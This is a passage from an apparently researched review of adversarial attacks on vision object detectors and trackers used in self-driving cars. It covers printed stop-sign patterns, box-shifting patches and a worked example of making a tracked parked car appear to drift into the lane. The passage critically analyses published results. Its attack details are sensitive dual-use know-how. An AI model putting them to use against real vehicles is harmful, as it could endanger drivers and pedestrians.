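| YOLOv3 (Darknet), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

In the last two columns, the attack aimed at the least likely class does more damage in every row, even though that class should be the harder target. One possible reason is that a strong push towards an implausible label removes the correct detection without always producing the false one, and accuracy falls to near zero either way. The attack may also have worked better. We can't tell which from the table, because accuracy scores don't distinguish relabeled objects from missing ones.

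In their later paper, Chow and colleagues defined a separate success rate for each kind of targeted attack, which avoids the problem. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) also builds on TOG and treats mislabeling and vanishing as separate goals.

### Moving a car into the wrong lane

Zhu and colleagues tested box shifting with a program that optimizes the shape and position of small patches as well as their colours, so that software trained to spot adversarial patches is more likely to miss them. They attacked Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv3, using 1,454 COCO photographs of people and 1,096 frames of driving video from five cities. Every target was large and unobstructed, and all four detectors found it before the attack.

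The experiments on driving frames had two tasks, making a car ahead vanish and "shifting a car to the wrong lane". Reported success rates for the second task ranged from 58.66% to 68.97%, depending on the detector, with patches limited to between 8% and 12% of the car's area.

An attack counts as successful if no box labeled "car" has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, regardless of lane. It can therefore succeed by moving the box left or right, shrinking it, or making the detector miss the car or call it a bus. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their successful attacks made the object vanish. They attacked one photograph of a person in seven ways, and two of the attacks left no person among the detections, but both counted as shifts. Because the results don't separate these outcomes, the reported rates are upper limits on how often a car's box moved, and the true rates could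 be far lower.

The boxes that did move often only just passed. In that photograph the other five attacks left IoUs between 44% and 50%. Suppose a box loses half its width on one side. Its IoU with the true box is then 0.5, but its centre has moved by only a quarter of the width, or 0.45 metres for a car 1.8 metres wide. A typical lane is about 3.5 metres wide. To place a centred car in the middle of the next lane, the false box would have to move almost two car widths, at which point it no longer overlaps the real car. (A car that is already close to the line needs a smaller shift.)

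The success rates also depend on the limit on patch area. Without the limit, at least 95% of the attacks succeeded, and the rates near 60% count only those that needed a small enough patch. The average area that the attack needed, as a percentage of the object's area, is more informative:

| Detector | Person, hiding | Person, box shift | Car, hiding | Car, box shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.36 | 13.85 | 4.67 | 8.01 |
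| Mask R-CNN | 9.70 | 14.11 | 4.68 | 7.93 |
| SSD | 6.39 | 8.83 | 3.88 | 7.91 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.61 | 8.31 | 2.81 | 11.66 |

For people, shifting the box took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much area as hiding the object, and for cars it took 1.7 to 4.1 times as much. This is odd because the shifting test is easier to pass. The hiding test requires that no correctly labeled box overlap the object at all, so any object that passes it also passes the shifting test. An attacker who only wanted a high score on the wrong-lane task would do better to hide the car.

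The extra area is probably the study's best evidence that moving a box is harder than removing it. The shifting loss has no confidence term, so it doesn't directly reward hiding the object. However, an attack with a better loss might need less area.

The hiding results have the opposite flaw because they count relabeled objects as hidden. In one example from the vanishing-car task, a patch from an older method made SSD label the car as a person with 49% confidence. This counted as a vanished car, although a planner would presumably still brake for a person in the same place.

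The patches became harder to spot. On the driving frames with shifted boxes, a simple classifier told attacked images from clean ones with 62.5% to 80.0% accuracy, compared with 84.7% to 95.3% for the other methods and 50% for guessing. But each image needed its own patches, and the search took about six minutes per image in a timing test on Faster R-CNN.

### Outlines and transformer detectors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, changed pixels along an object's outline instead of in a patch. They changed at most 5% of the object's area in their COCO experiments, but did not limit the new colours. They tested nine detectors on 1,000 images of people. Three of them produce their boxes with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models: DETR and its successors DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR.

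The relabeling attack lowered the confidence of the class "person" without targeting a specific replacement class. Before the attack, each detector correctly identified more than 90% of the people. After the strongest version, which also searches for the best pixels near the outline, none correctly identified more than 4.9%. Here too, the results don't distinguish people labeled as another class, such as "dog", from people the detector missed.

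Zhang and colleagues measured box shifting with complete IoU, counting a lower score as a better attack and a missing box as 0. Complete IoU, which YOLOv4's localization loss is based on, is lower than plain IoU if the box's centre or proportions are wrong. The average fell from 0.84 to 0.006 on SSD512, from 0.87 to 0.05 on Faster R-CNN and from 0.94 to 0.11 on DETR.

Such low numbers are a bad sign for an attack on a tracker, because the attack with the best shifting score may mostly hide people instead of moving their boxes. A standing person's box that moves sideways by half its width still has a complete IoU of about 0.3 with the true box. If many boxes had moved by that much or less, the average could not be so close to zero. At most 2% of the people on SSD512, about 18% on Faster R-CNN and about 36% on DETR can have had a box that close to the true one. All the others had a box farther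 off or none at all, and a tracker that requires an IoU of, say, 0.5 would not match any of those boxes to the person it was following.

The original DETR was unusually resistant to simple patches. With one square patch in the middle of the person, it correctly detected 91.8% of people, compared with 82.0% for Faster R-CNN and 9.8% for YOLOv3. This resistance is unlikely to come mainly from DETR's lack of a suppression step, which an attacker could otherwise exploit by using a high-scoring false box to delete the true one. DETR's two successors also lack this step and were easier to attack. They correctly detected only 0.9% and 0.4% of people after the strongest outline attack.

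Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much of the image the network uses at once. DETR can use the whole image, while Deformable DETR samples a few points. The order of the three detectors fits this explanation, but they also differ in training loss, which the researchers name as another possible cause.

Newer detectors can also be attacked. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of up to 100% in white-box tests on detectors that include YOLOv8 and one based on the Swin Transformer. The attack lowers the detector's confidence until no boxes remain, which makes it a hiding attack rather than one that moves boxes, despite the paper's title.

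Pham and colleagues chose this goal partly because they consider relabeling impractical when the attacker doesn't know the detector's classes. That objection seems to apply especially to open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a user names. Neither study tested that type. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues show that an attack can make a transformer detector mislabel an object, but not that the attacker can choose the new label, because their attack left it to chance.

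### Class loss, location loss and adversarial training

The two groups that attacked the class loss and the localization loss separately got very different results. Dong and colleagues raised one loss at a time on SSD, using PASCAL VOC images. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 1.8% under the class attack and to 4.5% under the localization attack. Choi and Tian did the same to YOLOv4 on KITTI, a set of driving images, also changing pixels by up to 8 brightness levels. Accuracy started at 80.1% and fell by 9.6 percentage points under the class attack and 10.7 under the localization attack. An attack on the third loss, for object presence, lowered accuracy by 55.8 points.

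Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each detector's class loss covers. In SSD, "background" is one of the classes, so an attack on the class loss can hide objects and create false ones as well as relabel real ones. YOLOv4 scores the presence of an object separately, and its class loss covers only the object's type. The small drop on YOLOv4 is therefore closer to the effect of relabeling alone. The class attack lowered accuracy even less, by 3.6 points, on a set of traffic photographs with eight classes, so the small drop may not be due to KITTI having only three (cars, cyclists and pedestrians).

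This is hard to reconcile with the TOG results, in which relabeling nearly eliminated YOLOv3's accuracy under almost the same pixel limit. TOG lowered the complete loss for chosen wrong labels, whereas Choi and Tian raised the class loss for the correct labels. The detectors and images also differed, and neither group's experiments isolate the cause of the discrepancy.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the detector during training and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked images. Dong and colleagues compare several versions of SSD on PASCAL VOC, again by mean average precision in per cent:

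| Training | Clean images | Class attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| With class attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| With localization attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| MTD (2019), the more damaging of the two for each image | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| RobustDet, the group's own method | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 |

In the second and third rows, the better protection against each type of attack came from training with the other type. Training with localization attacks protected slightly better against class attacks than training with class attacks did (23.7% versus 21.8%), and training with class attacks protected clearly better against localization attacks (32.2% versus 26.5%).

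The first three kinds of adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images by 26 to 31 percentage points, which would be unacceptable in a car. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to a conflict between clean and attacked images. A training step on either kind usually made the detector worse on the other.

RobustDet reduces the conflict by using different filters for different images. A small additional network estimates whether the image is under attack and mixes the filters accordingly. On PASCAL VOC, this lowered clean accuracy by only 2.7 points. On the harder COCO images, the better of two versions lost 5.3 points of clean accuracy and reached about 20% under either attack, less than half the ordinary detector's clean score of 42.0%. The additional network is also a possible target, so the group trained it with its own loss. Without that loss, one version's accuracy on PASCAL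 VOC under the class attack fell from 41.5% to 37.3%.

Choi and Tian found that training YOLOv4 with attacks on the object-presence loss raised its accuracy on KITTI under such an attack from 28.4% to 49.4%. Training with class attacks raised it to 39.3%, and training with localization attacks to 37.9%. They tested the trained detectors only against attacks on object presence and on all three losses together, so the results provide little evidence about relabeling or box shifting alone.

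Both groups trained and tested with faint changes spread over the whole image. A patch or an altered outline changes far fewer pixels but changes each one much more, so protection against faint changes may not work against patches or outlines. Zhang and colleagues tested their outlines against several defences, including image compression and a different training loss, but did not test them against adversarial training.

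## Printed signs and stickers: relabeling and creation results

Fooling a detector with a printed pattern is harder than with a digital one, and in 2017 researchers still disagreed about whether it was possible. Within a year they had shown that it was, but the evidence was clearer for hiding a sign than for making a detector report a chosen wrong object.

### The 2017 dispute

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues attacked YOLO with patterns that were each computed for a single photograph of a stop sign. They printed 100 cropped signs on A4 paper, each in a clean version and three attacked ones, and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The sheets are much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to several metres on the road. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those with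 the most effective pattern. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference.

Lu and colleagues concluded that a printed pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, so a car that took a majority vote over its recent frames would still recognise the sign. A drive towards poster-sized prints supported this, because the detector rarely misread an attacked sign. The one clear relabeling, a stop sign reported as a sports ball, lasted two frames, and they attributed it to ordinary detector error.

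The figures at 1.5 metres are weaker evidence than they seem, because YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at that distance, which left few detections for an attack to remove. One pattern, taken from an attack on a sign classifier, also became more effective with distance. It cut detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, although on only 30 signs. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the pattern being coarser and so easier to see from afar, which fits their view that each pattern has its own best distance. The result also suggests that expectation over transformation, which they had not used for any of their patterns, could get around their argument.

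In October the same four researchers examined another group's stop signs, which had fooled a sign classifier from many distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's videos, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as genuine ones. The classifier had received each sign already cropped from the frame and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to draw its own boxes, and because these are never quite exact, the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. Lu and colleagues thought that this shift might disrupt adversarial patterns in general, and saw no evidence yet of a pattern that could still work when the shift was combined with changes of scale, angle and light.

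Both papers showed that existing patterns failed, but those patterns were made for a single view or for a classifier. Nobody had yet tried a pattern optimized over many views against a detector. In December, three of the four authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), did so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed a single pattern from frames of 12 videos in which a camera approaches a stop sign, optimizing it to lower Faster R-CNN's "stop sign" score without targeting another class. When they digitally added the pattern to new frames, the detector either missed the sign or labeled it a kite.

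The researchers printed three such patterns and filmed them from a car, with a smaller, unaltered stop sign nearby for comparison. Faster R-CNN detected the two milder ones in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for the unaltered sign, so they had little effect. It detected the third, which the researchers called much more extreme, in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the unaltered sign.

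Even the third pattern's effect depended on the background. In the published counts, totaled by background, detection fell from 92% to 17% in front of trees, but only from 63% to 49% against the sky. Chen and colleagues objected that even people had trouble seeing the sign where its texture blended into the background. The trees alone can't explain the failure, since the detector found the unaltered sign in 92% of the frames with trees, but the pattern may have worked partly as camouflage.

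### ShapeShifter in print

*ShapeShifter* was the more convincing reply because it targeted specific wrong labels and left the sign readable to people. Chen and colleagues optimized the patterns over many simulated views and all of Faster R-CNN's proposals, as described earlier, and printed six stop signs. Two were meant to be detected as a person, two as a sports ball, and two had no target label. In each pair, one sign had a strong, conspicuous pattern and the other had a weaker one.

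They photographed every sign indoors from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The table shows the number of positions at which each label scored highest.

| Pattern | Chosen label | Another wrong label | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, strong | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sports ball, strong | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| No target, strong | – | 10 | 1 | 4 |
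| Person, weak | 2 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Sports ball, weak | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| No target, weak | – | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The strong person pattern succeeded in 87% of positions and the strong ball pattern in 40%. The weak versions succeeded in 13% and 27%, respectively. Part of that gap may come from the printing, since the strong signs were printed on a photo printer and the weak ones on a different, large-format machine. All six signs failed at a viewing angle of 60 degrees. The simulation had not included the distortion of such a steep angle.

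The 40% for the ball pattern counts only the positions where the detector labeled the sign a sports ball. In eight more positions the detector labeled it a cake, so the pattern produced a wrong label in 14 of 15 positions, one more than the person pattern did. Whether "cake" is as useful to the attacker as "sports ball" depends on what the attacker wants the car to do.

The 87% success rate, however, is generous, partly because Chen and colleagues counted every detection with a confidence of at least 0.3 instead of the software's default of 0.5. They described this as the stricter choice for an attacker. That is true for hiding, where a low-confidence "stop sign" still counts against the attack, but in relabeling a low-confidence "person" also counts in the attack's favour. At 0.5, the person pattern would have succeeded in only 9 of the 15 positions. The four lost positions were all 20 to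 30 feet away, where the confidence was between 0.41 and 0.49, and the sign would have disappeared from the list of detections there.

Faster R-CNN also still detected the stop sign more often than the success rate implies. In a separate count on the same 15 photographs, it listed a stop sign in three, although "stop sign" was the top label in only one. In the other two, it must have reported both a person and a stop sign. If relabeling requires removing the stop sign detection, the person pattern succeeded in 11 of the 15 photographs, or 73%.

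Chen and colleagues then tested the strong signs in a parking lot. They stood each one beside a real stop sign and filmed through the windscreen as they drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles per hour. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. Its results for the printed signs were as follows.

| Pattern | Frames | Wrong label | Stop sign | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
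| Person | 405 | 190 (person) | 1 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 (sports ball) | 0 | 284 |
| No target | 367 | 6 (bird) | 0 | 361 |

The person sign was thus a relabeling attack in 47% of the frames and a hiding attack in nearly all the rest. With this detector, a majority vote across frames would not have protected the car. "Stop sign" appeared in only one of the 405 frames, so it could hardly ever win, whatever span of frames the car voted over. But "person" would also have lost a vote over the whole drive, with 190 frames against the 214 in which the sign was hidden.

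A tracker might still have started tracking the person. At 24 frames a second, 190 frames last almost eight seconds, and the setting described earlier needs only 6 frames to open a track. It is unclear from the totals whether the "person" frames came in one long run or were scattered. Detections of the ball followed a clearer pattern, beginning as the car got closer.

The indoor results predicted the drive results poorly. Indoors, the strong pattern, which had no target class, made the detector report a clock at 0.99 confidence from every position between 10 and 20 feet. This was the most confident and steady relabeling of the experiment. On the drive, the detector never reported a clock and detected nothing in 98% of frames. Much of the drive took place beyond 40 feet, the limit of the indoor test, and the light was also different, so one can't say which change mattered more.

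The patterns transferred weakly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of each strong sign through seven other detectors trained on COCO. The seven still found a stop sign in 60 of 105 cases with the person pattern, 75 with the ball pattern, and 102 with the untargeted pattern. For the person pattern, detectors found the stop sign in anywhere from 1 of the 15 photographs to all 15, and both extremes were versions of Faster R-CNN that differed in the network that extracts image features. These counts record only whether a detector still found a stop sign. In the other 45 cases with the person pattern, the detectors may have sometimes reported a person and sometimes nothing.

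### A ball in the corner of the sign

The strong ball pattern has a round patch in its upper right corner that, as Chen and colleagues admit, looks like a painted baseball or tennis ball. On the drive, the detector put its "sports ball" box around this patch with high confidence. The detector therefore missed the stop sign and found a separate, smaller object on its surface, which in this report's terms combines a hiding attack with a creation attack.

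Nothing in the objective prevented it. The attack rewards a high "sports ball" score in every proposal, and a picture of a ball is an obvious way to raise the score of proposals around that corner. The success test also had no condition on the box. Chow and colleagues' test requires enough overlap with the original box, so it would presumably not count such a small box as mislabeling.

The person pattern has no features that people would recognise as a person, so the wrong label seems to come from the altered sign as a whole rather than from a picture drawn on it.

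If a relabeling attack works by hiding the original object and creating a false one, it can't succeed in more frames than the less successful of those two steps. An attack that hid the sign in 90% of frames and created a false object in 60% would do both in at most 60%, or in 54% if the two were independent. A relabeling rate well above the creation rate on the same detector would suggest that the attack changes the original object's label directly.

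### Stickers read as stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, whose signs had failed against detectors in October 2017, extended their method to YOLOv2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They mostly tried to hide stop signs from the detector. A printed poster over a stop sign kept YOLOv2 from reporting a stop sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Two rectangular stickers did so in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. These rates count every frame without a "stop sign" entry, so they may include some frames in which YOLOv2 gave the sign another label.

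Eykholt and colleagues also introduced a "creation attack", which uses stickers that people see as abstract patterns but YOLOv2 detects as stop signs. They set YOLOv2 to report a box when its confidence, the product of its object and class probabilities, exceeded 0.1. Their program therefore first raised the object probability of a box at the sticker to 0.2, then stopped increasing it and raised the stop sign probability instead. Once the stop sign probability passes 0.5, the product passes 0.1 and YOLOv2 reports the box.

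With several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, all filmed from within 10 feet, YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues call the result preliminary because they spent much less time on creation than on hiding and simulated fewer viewing conditions. They found creation more sensitive than hiding to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement.

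An attack that works in even 25% of frames could affect a commercial sign reader that stores a sign once it has detected it. But a sticker that first works at 10 feet (3 metres) is too late to affect much of the approach.

The same paper lists an attack that keeps an object's box but changes its label as possible future work. It describes *ShapeShifter* as concurrent work, but compares it with its own work in terms of posters and stickers, not labels.

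*APRICOT* (2019) is a public collection of photographs of printed patches meant to trigger false detections of ten COCO classes in three detectors. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which added exact outlines of the patches, reports 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. Six patches are for developing a defence and 54 are for testing it. Researchers can use the collection to compare defences on real prints instead of simulated ones, but all the patches are intended to create objects, so a good result does not show that a defence works against attacks that change a sign's label.

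Reports of very high success for printed signs often concern classifiers. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes altered advertisements and harmless signs that a recognition system classified as a chosen traffic sign, with success above 95% both in print and on screen. For a driver, a system that reads an advertisement as a speed limit sign has suffered a creation attack. But the objection of October 2017 also applies here, since a detector must first put a box around the advertisement.

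Work on both kinds of attack continued in 2025. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* deals with creation, since "appearance attack" is another name for it. Pavlitska and colleagues attempted a relabeling attack on a detector using printed traffic-light posters.

### Creation and relabeling in the same experiment

Attack success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different detectors, distances and tests for success. Three groups have each tried hiding, creation and relabeling within a single study.

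In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022; not the group behind the attack on trackers) trained YOLOv5 on photographs of Chinese traffic signs and made four kinds of printed sign. The first hid a 40 speed limit sign from the detector. The second started from a blank image and was meant to be detected as a limit of 5. The third made the detector classify the 40 as any other sign, and the fourth made it classify the 40 as a 60.

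Their losses differ in a way that matters for the comparison. Let $P$ be the detector's score for the presence of any object in a box, $V_y$ its score for the true class and $V_{y'}$ its score for the chosen false one. Leaving out weights, averages and the penalty for visible changes, three of the losses are:

$$L_{\text{hide}}=\frac{1}{1-P},\qquad L_{\text{create}}=\frac{1}{P\,V_{y'}},\qquad L_{\text{any label}}=\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{1-V_y}$$

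The third loss explicitly rewards the attack for keeping the object on the list. If $V_y$ has fallen to 0.1 and $P$ is still 0.9, the loss is about 2.2. If $P$ has also fallen to 0.1, and the sign has practically vanished, the loss is about 11. The loss for a chosen label also contains $1/P$ and adds a term that rewards a high $V_{y'}$.

In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound instead of printed signs or stickers. They aimed it at the motion sensors of a camera's image stabiliser, which then compensated for movements that had not happened and blurred the picture. A search program looked for blurs that would fool the detector, using only the labels and scores the detector returns. For creation, the search favours a false box that overlaps existing objects as little as possible, and for relabeling, one that overlaps the original box as much as possible. The relabeling criterion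 rules out the ball in the corner more firmly than the success test in *ShapeShifter* does.

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses printed patches that are harmless until sound blurs the camera image in a particular way. The team shares members with the *Poltergeist* group but not with the earlier study of shifted boxes. They tested hiding and creation on the road against YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, but tested relabeling only on image classifiers and only in simulation.

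The table gives the physical results in per cent. For *TPatch* it includes only tests on the detector for which each patch was made.

| Study | Hiding | Creation | Relabeling | Basis of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 96.5 | 60.5 | 90.5 (any label), 92.9 (chosen label) | Frames of a drive, 0 to 30 m |
| Ji and colleagues | 98.3 | 43.7 | 43.1 | Attacks on a phone camera in a moving vehicle, four scenes |
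| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 86.4 | Not tested on a detector | Best 150 consecutive frames |

Hiding was the most successful attack in all three studies. The ranking of creation and relabeling varied. On printed signs, relabeling had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than creation, and with blurred images the two rates were equal.

Part of the 30-point gap between relabeling and creation comes from how successes were counted. Jia and colleagues divide the creation successes by all frames, but the relabeling successes only by the frames in which the detector read the ordinary sign correctly. The relabeling count therefore leaves out many distant frames, where creation did worst. In their separate daytime tests, creation almost always failed beyond 25 metres. At constant speed, about a sixth of the frames fall between 25 and 30 metres. If creation never succeeded there, leaving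 those frames out would raise its rate to about 73%, still well below the 93% for relabeling.

Another problem is that the 90.5% for "any label" may include frames in which the detector missed the sign entirely, because a frame counts as a success if the detector doesn't report the 40. The figure for the chosen label is more reliable evidence of relabeling, since the detector had to report a 60.

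The rest of the difference probably reflects the labels involved. A 40 sign and a 60 sign share their round shape, border and zero, so the relabeling attack had to change little more than one digit, while the creation attack had to produce a whole sign from a blank image. The relabeling rate is also far above the creation rate here, as one would expect if the attack changed the class of the existing sign rather than hiding it and creating another. This is only an indication, because the false labels differed (a 60 for relabeling and a 5 for creation). The advantage of relabeling may disappear for pairs as unlike as a stop sign and a sports ball.

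Other results also show that an attack's success depends heavily on the target label. In simulation, Ji and colleagues could make YOLOv5 report a nonexistent car in 90.5% of street scenes, but a nonexistent stop sign in only 3.0%. In tests on classifiers, Zhu and colleagues could make one network report a traffic light more than 99% of the time, but a trolleybus only 0.04% of the time. An average success rate for "creation" or "relabeling" therefore mostly reflects which classes the researchers picked.

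The 86.4% creation rate in *TPatch* is much higher than the other two creation rates, but it covers only the best stretch of each run. Over a whole run of about 300 frames, the rate could be as low as 43%. The 86.4% is also an average across detectors, with rates ranging from 64% on Faster R-CNN to 100% on YOLOv3. In simulation, creation was slightly easier than hiding (91.9% against 88.4%), but on the road hiding was easier. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a sticker on a real sign helps to hide it from any detector by damaging the sign's own features. Blur without the patch hid the sign in only 3.3% of frames.

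Small changes in the setting can affect success more than the choice of attack does. When Jia and colleagues raised the printed signs from 1.5 to 5.5 metres above the ground, the success rate of the 40-to-60 sign rose from 3% to 57% at distances of 25 to 30 metres and from 54% to 96% at 20 to 25 metres, but fell sharply within 10 metres. At night, the same attack almost always failed at close range.

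The weakness at long range on the lower sign may come from the optimization. Jia and colleagues simulated large signs, between a tenth and half the width of the image, 80% of the time, because the optimization had trouble converging on small ones. But in the camera of an approaching car, the sign is small for most of the approach. Wang and colleagues later corrected this mismatch for hiding attacks.

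All these rates except those for blur come from attackers who knew the detector. Jia and colleagues also ran videos of their signs through four other detectors trained on the same photographs. The figures are success rates in per cent for signs filmed head-on from up to 30 metres.

| Detector | Hiding | Relabeling, any label | Creation | Relabeling, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0 | 99.8 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
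| SSD | 95.4 | 100 | 28.2 | 46.4 |
| RetinaNet | 71.0 | 52.2 | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| CenterNet | 97.6 | 47.8 | 19.7 | 0 |

Creation and relabeling to a chosen label now have similar averages, 29% and 27%, although chosen relabeling had a large lead on YOLOv5. Hiding still averages 90%. *TPatch* also reports more success with hiding than with creation on the road. In the best 150 frames, patches made for one detector hid a sign from a different detector 98.3% of the time but created a sign 64.2% of the time.

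Jia and colleagues explain this by what each attack has to do. A hiding attack only has to damage the features that detectors use to recognise a sign, and different detectors seem to use similar features. Creation and chosen relabeling have to supply features associated with the false class in a particular network, and another network may not respond to them. This explanation fits the table well.

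They also point out that RetinaNet and CenterNet are bad at finding small signs, which would lower both detectors' figures at long range. That can't be the main reason for the zero in the last column, because the relabeling rates count only frames in which the detector had identified the ordinary sign correctly, and CenterNet did not report a 60 in any of them, near or far.

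## Moved boxes in object tracking and driving simulation

A self-driving car uses a tracker to estimate how the vehicles around it are moving. The tracker smooths out the detector's mistakes. This protects against hiding attacks, because a track can continue for many frames without a detection, but it makes box-shifting attacks more powerful. A few misplaced boxes can give a parked car a false sideways velocity, which the tracker keeps using after the attack stops.

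### How a tracker follows a car

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia and colleagues attacked the most common kind of tracker, which works as described earlier and uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements. The tracker pairs the filter's predicted boxes with new detections to minimize the total mismatch, and rejects pairs with too little overlap. For each match, the filter moves the track part of the way from the predicted position to the detected one and adjusts the velocity in the same direction.

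A setting called the measurement noise covariance determines how large these corrections are. The higher its value, the more closely the track follows its own prediction rather than new detections.

Ma and colleagues looked at the 15 trackers with public code that scored best on MOT17, a standard tracking test, and found that 87% of them wait before opening or closing a track.

The 60-frame wait before a track closes defeats most hiding attacks. Jia and colleagues set the minimum success rate at 98.3%, which is 59 out of 60, but this is only a rough guide because a single detection restarts the count. If frames fail independently, an attack that hides a car in 98% of frames takes about 118 frames on average, or four seconds, to hide it in 60 in a row. At 95% it takes 14 seconds, and at 90% about three minutes. With Apollo's limit of 6 missing frames, the 90% attack needs only about 9 frames.

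### One false box, frame by frame

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is parked to the right of the driving lane, with its centre 3 metres from the lane's centre. An approaching vehicle's camera films it squarely from behind at 30 frames a second. This example ignores the approach to keep the arithmetic simple, so the true box stays in one place.

The tracker accepts a match at an IoU of 0.5 or more, which allows a shift of up to 0.60 metres by the formula given earlier. At each match, it moves the track half the distance from the prediction to the detection and adds a fifth of that distance to the velocity per frame. It opens tracks after 6 detections and closes them after 60 missing frames. The filter settings of a half and a fifth are assumptions for this example, not the settings of any product.

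The attack follows the procedure of Jia and colleagues: it shifts the box once, then only hides the object. Distances in the table are measured in metres from the real car towards the lane.

| Frame | Detector's report | Predicted position of the track | Position after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real box | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Box shifted by 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0.54 | 0.54 |
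| 4 | Real box | 0.66 | 0.66 (no match) |
| 9 | Real box, for the sixth time in a row | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 24 | Real box | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 61 | Real box | 7.50 | Track closes |

The single false box gives the track a sideways velocity of 0.12 metres per frame, or 3.6 metres per second. In frame 2 the prediction is only 0.42 metres from the real car. If the attack stopped there, the real box would match the track and pull it back. Hiding the car for two frames lets the track drift out of range, so the real box no longer matches when it returns in frame 4. Hiding the car for three frames without the shifted box would not have worked, because the track would have stayed on the parked car.

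After the attack, the false track keeps moving. It overlaps the path of a 1.8-metre-wide vehicle for one second, from frame 9 to frame 38, and reaches the middle of the lane in frame 24. The real car has no track of its own until frame 9.

The result depends heavily on the settings. If the filter corrects position by only a quarter of the distance and velocity by a twentieth, one shifted box needs about 15 hidden frames after it. The attacker would do better to shift the box in three successive frames, each time by 0.60 metres from the new prediction. If the tracker closes tracks after 6 missing frames, the false track in the table disappears in frame 7, 1.02 metres from the parked car and just short of the vehicle's path. Such a short lifetime makes hiding easier but limits how long a false track can last. (The planner may still react earlier if it expects the sideways motion to continue.)

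Jia and colleagues describe two uses of this effect. In a move-in attack, a roadside car seems to enter the lane, which could cause an emergency stop. In a move-out attack, the car ahead seems to leave the lane, so the vehicle behind may hit it.

If the tracker keeps a lost track for 60 frames and needs 6 detections in a row to start a new one, the false track can last two seconds after the attack, but the real car is missing for only about 0.2 seconds. At 40 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels 22 metres in two seconds and 2.2 metres in 0.2 seconds. A move-out attack therefore seems to require the attacker to keep hiding the car. Hiding it is much easier at this stage, since the attacker only has to prevent six detections in a row. If frames fail independently, a pattern that hides the car in half of the frames would keep it off the tracker's list for about four seconds on average.

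### The first tests on recorded video

Jia and colleagues tested the idea against the YOLOv3 detector on 20 clips chosen from 100 random ones in Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos. In ten clips, the attack tried to make a parked car appear to move in. In the other ten, it tried to make a car ahead appear to move out. An attack succeeded if, after it stopped, the real car's box no longer matched any existing track.

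The attack needed two to three successive frames on average, and its success rate was nearly 100% with three. Results were similar when the tracker was set to close a track after 5 frames and open one after 2. The hiding attack used for comparison had a success rate of at most about 25% before the track's lifetime ran out. It succeeded occasionally because the camera vehicle turned while the object was hidden, so the object reappeared away from its predicted position.

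One attacked frame was enough in 50% of cases with a measurement noise covariance of 0.1, and in 30% with 0.01. This is surprising because the lower value gives new boxes more weight in the filter, so a single false box should have more influence. With 20 clips, however, the difference is only four clips. Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames. Jia and colleagues explain that a parked car already seems to move outwards as the vehicle approaches, so a push towards the road changes its velocity more.

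These rates apply only if the attacker can make the detector report the chosen boxes. According to Ma and colleagues, Jia and colleagues set the positions of the false boxes by hand instead of getting them from an attacked detector. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the full attack, including the patch, it succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests (8.3% on YOLOX and 24.8% on three other detectors) and in none of their physical tests. Jia and colleagues' experiment therefore shows a weakness in the tracker, but not that a patch can reliably exploit it.

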